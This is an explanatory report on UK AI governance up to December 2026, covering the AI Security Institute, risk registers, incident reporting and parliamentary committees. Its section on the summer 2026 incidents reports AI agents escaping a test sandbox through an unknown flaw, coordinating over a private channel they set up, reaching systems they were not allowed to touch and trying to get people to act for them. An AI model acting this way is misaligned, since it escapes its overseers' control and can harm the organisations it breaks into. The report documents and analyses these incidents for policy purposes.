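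In an interim report on the governance of AI, published on 31 August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The committee expected this to be the last chance to legislate before a general election, and warned that the EU and the United States might otherwise set the standards. The bill could include a duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, a duty Ada also wanted, in a stronger form. The King's Speech contained no such bill.

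### What "AI safety" meant

The government had given the Taskforce a mandate to research "AI safety" and was planning an international summit on the subject for the autumn. Ada welcomed both, but was concerned that "safety" would come to mean only the dangers of the most advanced models. It wanted the term to cover four kinds of harm:

- **Accidental harm**, such as a self-driving car crash or a recruitment system that discriminates.
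- **Misuse**, such as people generating misinformation with a chatbot.
- **Structural harm**, such as the effect of automation on jobs or of misinformation on democracy.
- **Upstream harm**, which occurs while companies build the systems, such as poor working conditions or the improper use of personal data.

There was a serious case for concentrating on frontier AI. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that some experts expected dangerous capabilities to emerge rapidly, leaving policymakers little time to react. The UK Government later argued that highly capable general-purpose systems posed some of the greatest potential risks, yet existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. By this reasoning, a model that could help someone design a weapon may have no regulator, while a biased lending tool already has one.

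The dispute therefore depends partly on how well existing law handles ordinary harm. AWO's analysis suggests that it does so reasonably well in finance but poorly in the workplace and the benefits system. This supports Ada's wish for a broad definition, but it doesn't show that frontier risks deserve less attention.

Ada tried to reconcile the two sides by arguing that documented harms and possible "existential" threats to humanity's survival require the same institutional capabilities, above all the power to look "upstream" at developers. This is plausible for foundation models, since a regulator with access to a developer's test results could look for both bias and dangerous knowledge. The argument is less convincing for simpler tools. An employer's scheduling software may not use a foundation model, and notice of a training run would not help the employer's staff. A government with limited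 money would still have had to choose between testing new models and strengthening other bodies, such as the equality regulator.

The Commons committee listed 12 challenges for AI governance, including bias, privacy, employment and a possible threat to human life. The February 2024 response also used a broad definition, and discussed societal harm, deliberate misuse and the risks of increasingly autonomous systems. But the new AI Safety Institute, the government's main testing body, was to focus on the most advanced systems, so its scope was narrower than the definition.

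### The February 2024 response

The government received 409 written responses to its consultation. Nearly all of those who answered the question about the new functions supported delivering them centrally, and some wanted the risk function first.

By February 2024, less than a year after the white paper, the UK Government had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across the economy. The Government promised to consult that year on a register that would serve as a "single source of truth" about AI risks for regulators, departments and outside groups. The team would also use horizon scanning to monitor emerging trends. This was close to the central monitoring that Ada had wanted.

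A risk register might list discrimination in recruitment, whereas a repository of harms would record which tool rejected which group of applicants, and when. The government's roadmap for 2024 included no such repository, no regular collection of compute data and no notification system for training runs. The response did suggest using compute, together with capability tests, to decide which developers any future law should cover.

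The government allocated £10 million for regulators to develop skills and tools. Shared among all of them, this was far below the sums Ada had in mind. The government also asked 14 regulatory bodies to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, including an analysis of the risks in their sectors. Officials could learn a good deal from these plans, but each body could choose its own format, so the plans fell short of what Ada meant by monitoring.

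Much else remained voluntary. Regulators had no new legal duty to apply the principles, although most respondents to that question had favoured one. Seven AI companies had published their safety policies at the government's request, and leading developers had pledged to give the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems. The institute's arrangements for exchanging information would also be voluntary. Central government departments, however, would have to publish standard records of the algorithmic tools they used in making decisions.

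Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who writes about public procurement, found "very little movement" from the original proposals and described the regulatory structure as still under construction. That is a fair judgement of the law, but it understates the growth in staff. The department responsible had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the new institute.

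The policy chapters of the response reproduce a diagram from Ada's explainer on foundation models but do not cite *Keeping an eye on AI*. It is unclear whether any parliamentary report cites it. The new risk team is weak evidence of Ada's influence, because the white paper had already proposed central risk monitoring.

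## How much of it did the UK have by the end of 2026?

By early December 2026 the UK government had a strong team for testing the most advanced AI models. It had much less of the regular information on incidents, computing power and planned training runs that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted from its three pilots. Ministers were studying how companies might report AI incidents, but no general law required companies to report them.

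| What Ada proposed | The UK position in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise inside government | The AI Security Institute, with over a hundred technical experts | Developers give access voluntarily |
| Central monitoring of AI risks | A risk register, begun in a department that no longer exists | Departments share their risks voluntarily |
| Public repository of harms | No sign of an official one | None |
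| Incident reporting | Under study for AI; a bill on cyber attacks before Parliament | None yet for AI incidents as such |
| Regular data on compute | No sign of an official series | None |
| Notice of large training runs | No sign of a notification scheme | None |
| Information on social effects | A labour market assessment, a dataset drawn from company reports, and records of government algorithms | Government policy requires only the last, and only from central departments |

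Older duties in particular fields, such as the duty to report a data breach, still apply when AI causes the problem.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Ada had suggested should run its pilots. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute two months later, at the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff.

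AISI studies what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose, and works with developers to make these models more secure before release. Work in this field includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that such exercises had shown that models can get round safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting".

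AISI relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Ada had seen this weakness in voluntary arrangements three years earlier.

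Some of AISI's work fits Ada's definition of monitoring because it repeats comparable tests on successive models. In May 2026 it published results for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, which it ranks by how long they take a human expert. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, that the length of the tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. An undated submission to UK Parliament cites an earlier AISI report in which relevant capabilities doubled roughly every eight months. If the two figures measure the same thing, progress has sped up, a change that only repeated testing could have detected.

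AISI seems to have the access to decision-makers that Whittlestone and Clark had feared such a body might lack. It wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 about the growing risks, and the government published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day at his request. Burnham told MPs "we're at the tipping point", citing AISI's warning that AI could advance faster than humans can control it (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*).

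### Why testing a model is not the same as monitoring its use

A test before release can show that a model favours some names over others when it ranks job applications, but not how many employers use the model for this or how many applicants never got an interview as a result. *Under the radar?*, Ada's 2024 study of how people evaluate foundation models, found such tests useful but not enough on their own to establish that a model is safe in real conditions.

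Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, set out what governments would need to know after release. They divided it into three kinds of information:

- **Integration:** which products and industries use a model.
- **Application use:** what people do with those products.
- **Impacts and incidents:** the harm and benefit that follow, including near misses.

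Companies that run models on their servers usually hold the first kind, and companies that build products on top of those models usually hold the second. Stein and colleagues suggested that governments start by asking for fairly simple figures, such as how heavily each industry uses a model, sorted by the industrial codes statisticians already use. Most of the value would come from linking the figures. For example, if reports of unfair rejections doubled while use of AI in recruitment tripled, the tools might be getting better, but a count of incidents alone would suggest they were getting worse.

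They also described several obstacles. People type private information into AI systems, so officials would need anonymised data or users' consent. Usage figures broken down by industry could show competitors where to find customers. Open-weight models are harder to monitor because their developers publish the models' internal numerical values, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run them, so there may be no large company to ask about their use. This last obstacle has grown. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which British organisations can easily adopt.

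Some of this monitoring might not need an AI law. Stein and colleagues pointed out that the Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. They offered the Act as a model for AI reporting, but using it directly may also be a quicker way to get basic figures on AI use than waiting for a new law. The surveys would not produce test results or accounts of what went wrong inside a laboratory.

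AISI has begun to collect some data on AI use. Its AI Risk Observatory, released in April 2026, is a dataset of what UK companies write in their annual reports about adopting AI and about its risks and harms. The law firm Burges Salmon's *How do UK companies report on AI adoption risks and harms* notes that the dataset sorts reports by year of publication, so figures for 2026 may describe 2025. The dataset can show how fast companies start to mention AI, but it is a poor guide to harm, because companies write annual reports for investors and have little reason to describe, for example, an applicant whom their software wrongly rejected.

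### What became of the central risk function

The team the government recruited after the white paper became the Central AI Risk Function in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that DSIT's AI risk register covered the full spectrum of AI risks. The 2025 National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country, calls AI a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge.

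The register depends partly on what other departments pass on. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the central team, so that officials can decide which risks to analyse in depth. This is sensible, but it falls short of the public repository of cases that Ada wanted. Stein and colleagues had suggested that, as a cheap first step, the team search public sources for evidence of harm and use it to quantify the risks in its register. It is unclear whether the team did so.

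In July 2026, after Burnham became Prime Minister, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and split its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), says that AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector would move to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the one from 2023, would lead overall strategy from the centre of government. The fact sheet does not mention the risk function or its register, so it is unclear who now maintains them. Moving AISI closer to the Prime Minister may help its warnings get attention, but a reorganisation can disrupt a long-running record, whose value depends on someone continuing to update it in the same way.

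### The incidents of summer 2026

Incident reporting became a higher priority after AI agents repeatedly did things their operators had not intended. Narayan's written statement of 7 September covered incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each case, operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little further involvement. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents set up their own communication channel and coordinated over several days. Some agents reached real systems they were not supposed to touch, and some tried to get people to act for them.

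Narayan stressed that all of this had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some tasks could not be completed as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and kept acting on that assumption after they reached the real internet. Narayan argued that existing security practice and close monitoring of the agents would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

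That is more reassuring about the technology than about the people running it, who evidently had not taken the precautions. The organisations that the agents affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. So the controls were missing mainly among those running the agents, and an investigator would have to look there for the cause.

After its own incident, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it has since tightened that access and begun to monitor evaluations in real time. AISI was right to publish, but it was investigating itself. If the government creates Ada's repository, somebody outside AISI should probably examine AISI's cases.

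GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face breach, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and what confidence the government had in developers' tests before release. Narayan's statement three days later listed new spending and guidance but no duty on developers to report. The spending included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

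### What is law and what is under study

The government went further on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. They would also look at the risk of autonomous systems escaping human oversight. Officials still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. This plan to examine the idea is the closest the government has come to Ada's proposal on incidents.

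The Bill deals mainly with cyber attacks. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Firms would have to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours, and those that failed to comply would face tougher fines. Parliament had not yet passed the Bill.

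A hospital supplier might therefore have to report a serious attack on it by an AI agent, but a developer whose agent escaped from a test and broke into a company outside these sectors might not have to report it. A cyber law would also be unlikely to cover an employer whose recruitment software rejected people because of their names, since there was no attack. According to the submission to UK Parliament on the Bill, there was also no requirement for authorities to pass information about incidents to AISI, which would need it to spot patterns. Later amendments may have changed this.

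The Bill may also not cover the attack that prompted the November announcement, a break-in to systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services, so it had not yet decided that they should.

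Burnham also proposed four international "guardrails", one of which is that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Britain would seek agreement on them when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. If other countries agreed, the guardrails could apply to foreign laboratories that British law does not cover, a problem Ada recognised but did not solve. For now they are a diplomatic aim and do not oblige anyone to report anything.

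### Compute, training runs and effects on society

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI. There is no sign of a UK requirement to notify officials of large training runs, or of regular official statistics on how much compute organisations use. AISI may learn about some new models from developers who volunteer the information, but each developer decides when to tell it and how much.

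The UK has done more work on AI's effects on society. In January 2026 the government published an assessment of what AI can do and how it might affect the UK labour market. This will count as monitoring in Ada's sense only if officials repeat it. Central departments must also publish records of their algorithmic tools, which give the public some information about government software. The records don't cover tools used by private employers, landlords and lenders, which can affect people just as much.

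### Two committees and the government's case

Two parliamentary committees concluded in autumn 2026 that the existing arrangements were not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reporting on 18 November, identified ten gaps. Several closely match Ada's concerns, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. Others go well beyond monitoring, such as no power to halt a model's deployment and no definition of acceptable risk. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator.

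The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, looked at people already affected by AI systems. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that fell disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates AI regulation, which leaves some people without redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or fix faults. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

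Ada wanted a central body to connect complaints from different sectors and take them to the developer. AISI can question developers, but its job is to study the most advanced models, and nothing suggests that it collects complaints from the regulators of prisons or workplaces. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government still defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating both accidental and deliberate harm. But its main new measures in autumn 2026 concerned frontier models, cyber attacks and biological threats.

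The government argues that expertise matters at least as much as law. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that early laws against child labour achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. He also argued that no country can deal with the risks of AI by itself, since companies develop models across borders and distribute some of them openly. The November Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

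Much of this is right. A reporting law would achieve little if nobody in government could understand the reports, and AISI gives the UK people who can. But the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, whereas AISI has no power to demand anything from a developer. Narayan's example therefore supports having both experts and legal powers.

In June 2026, a peer opening a Lords debate called the government's approach to AI largely "wait-and-see" and voluntary (Westminster Brief, *AI Regulation Bill*). The government had earlier promised an AI bill, but a witness told Parliament it would probably be too narrow to deal with existing systems. On 1 December 2026, the government was still declining to commit to new AI laws, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

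### Did Ada influence any of this?

Little public evidence suggests that Ada's report directly influenced the government. The Foundation Model Taskforce existed before the report was published, so the report cannot have prompted the decision to build expertise in government. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had also spent years tracking AI for the State of AI Report, which he co-wrote and which was one of the trackers Ada reviewed.

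The case that Ada influenced the government is a little stronger on incident reporting, which Ada proposed well before the government took it up. But other groups also asked for it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called the lack of incident reporting "a concerning gap in the UK's regulatory plans" and suggested practical steps to DSIT for closing it. It pointed to more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Connor Dunlop, who contributed to Ada's report and was still at Ada in 2024, made a similar case with Stein and Bernardi. Their paper is evidence that people at Ada kept making the argument, but not of whether officials accepted it.

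Ministers explained the autumn 2026 measures by pointing to the summer's incidents, AISI's findings and the attack on the DWP. Neither Narayan's September statement nor the November announcement mentions Ada. Its work may have reached officials through meetings or the department that funded it, but the incidents are enough to explain the timing.
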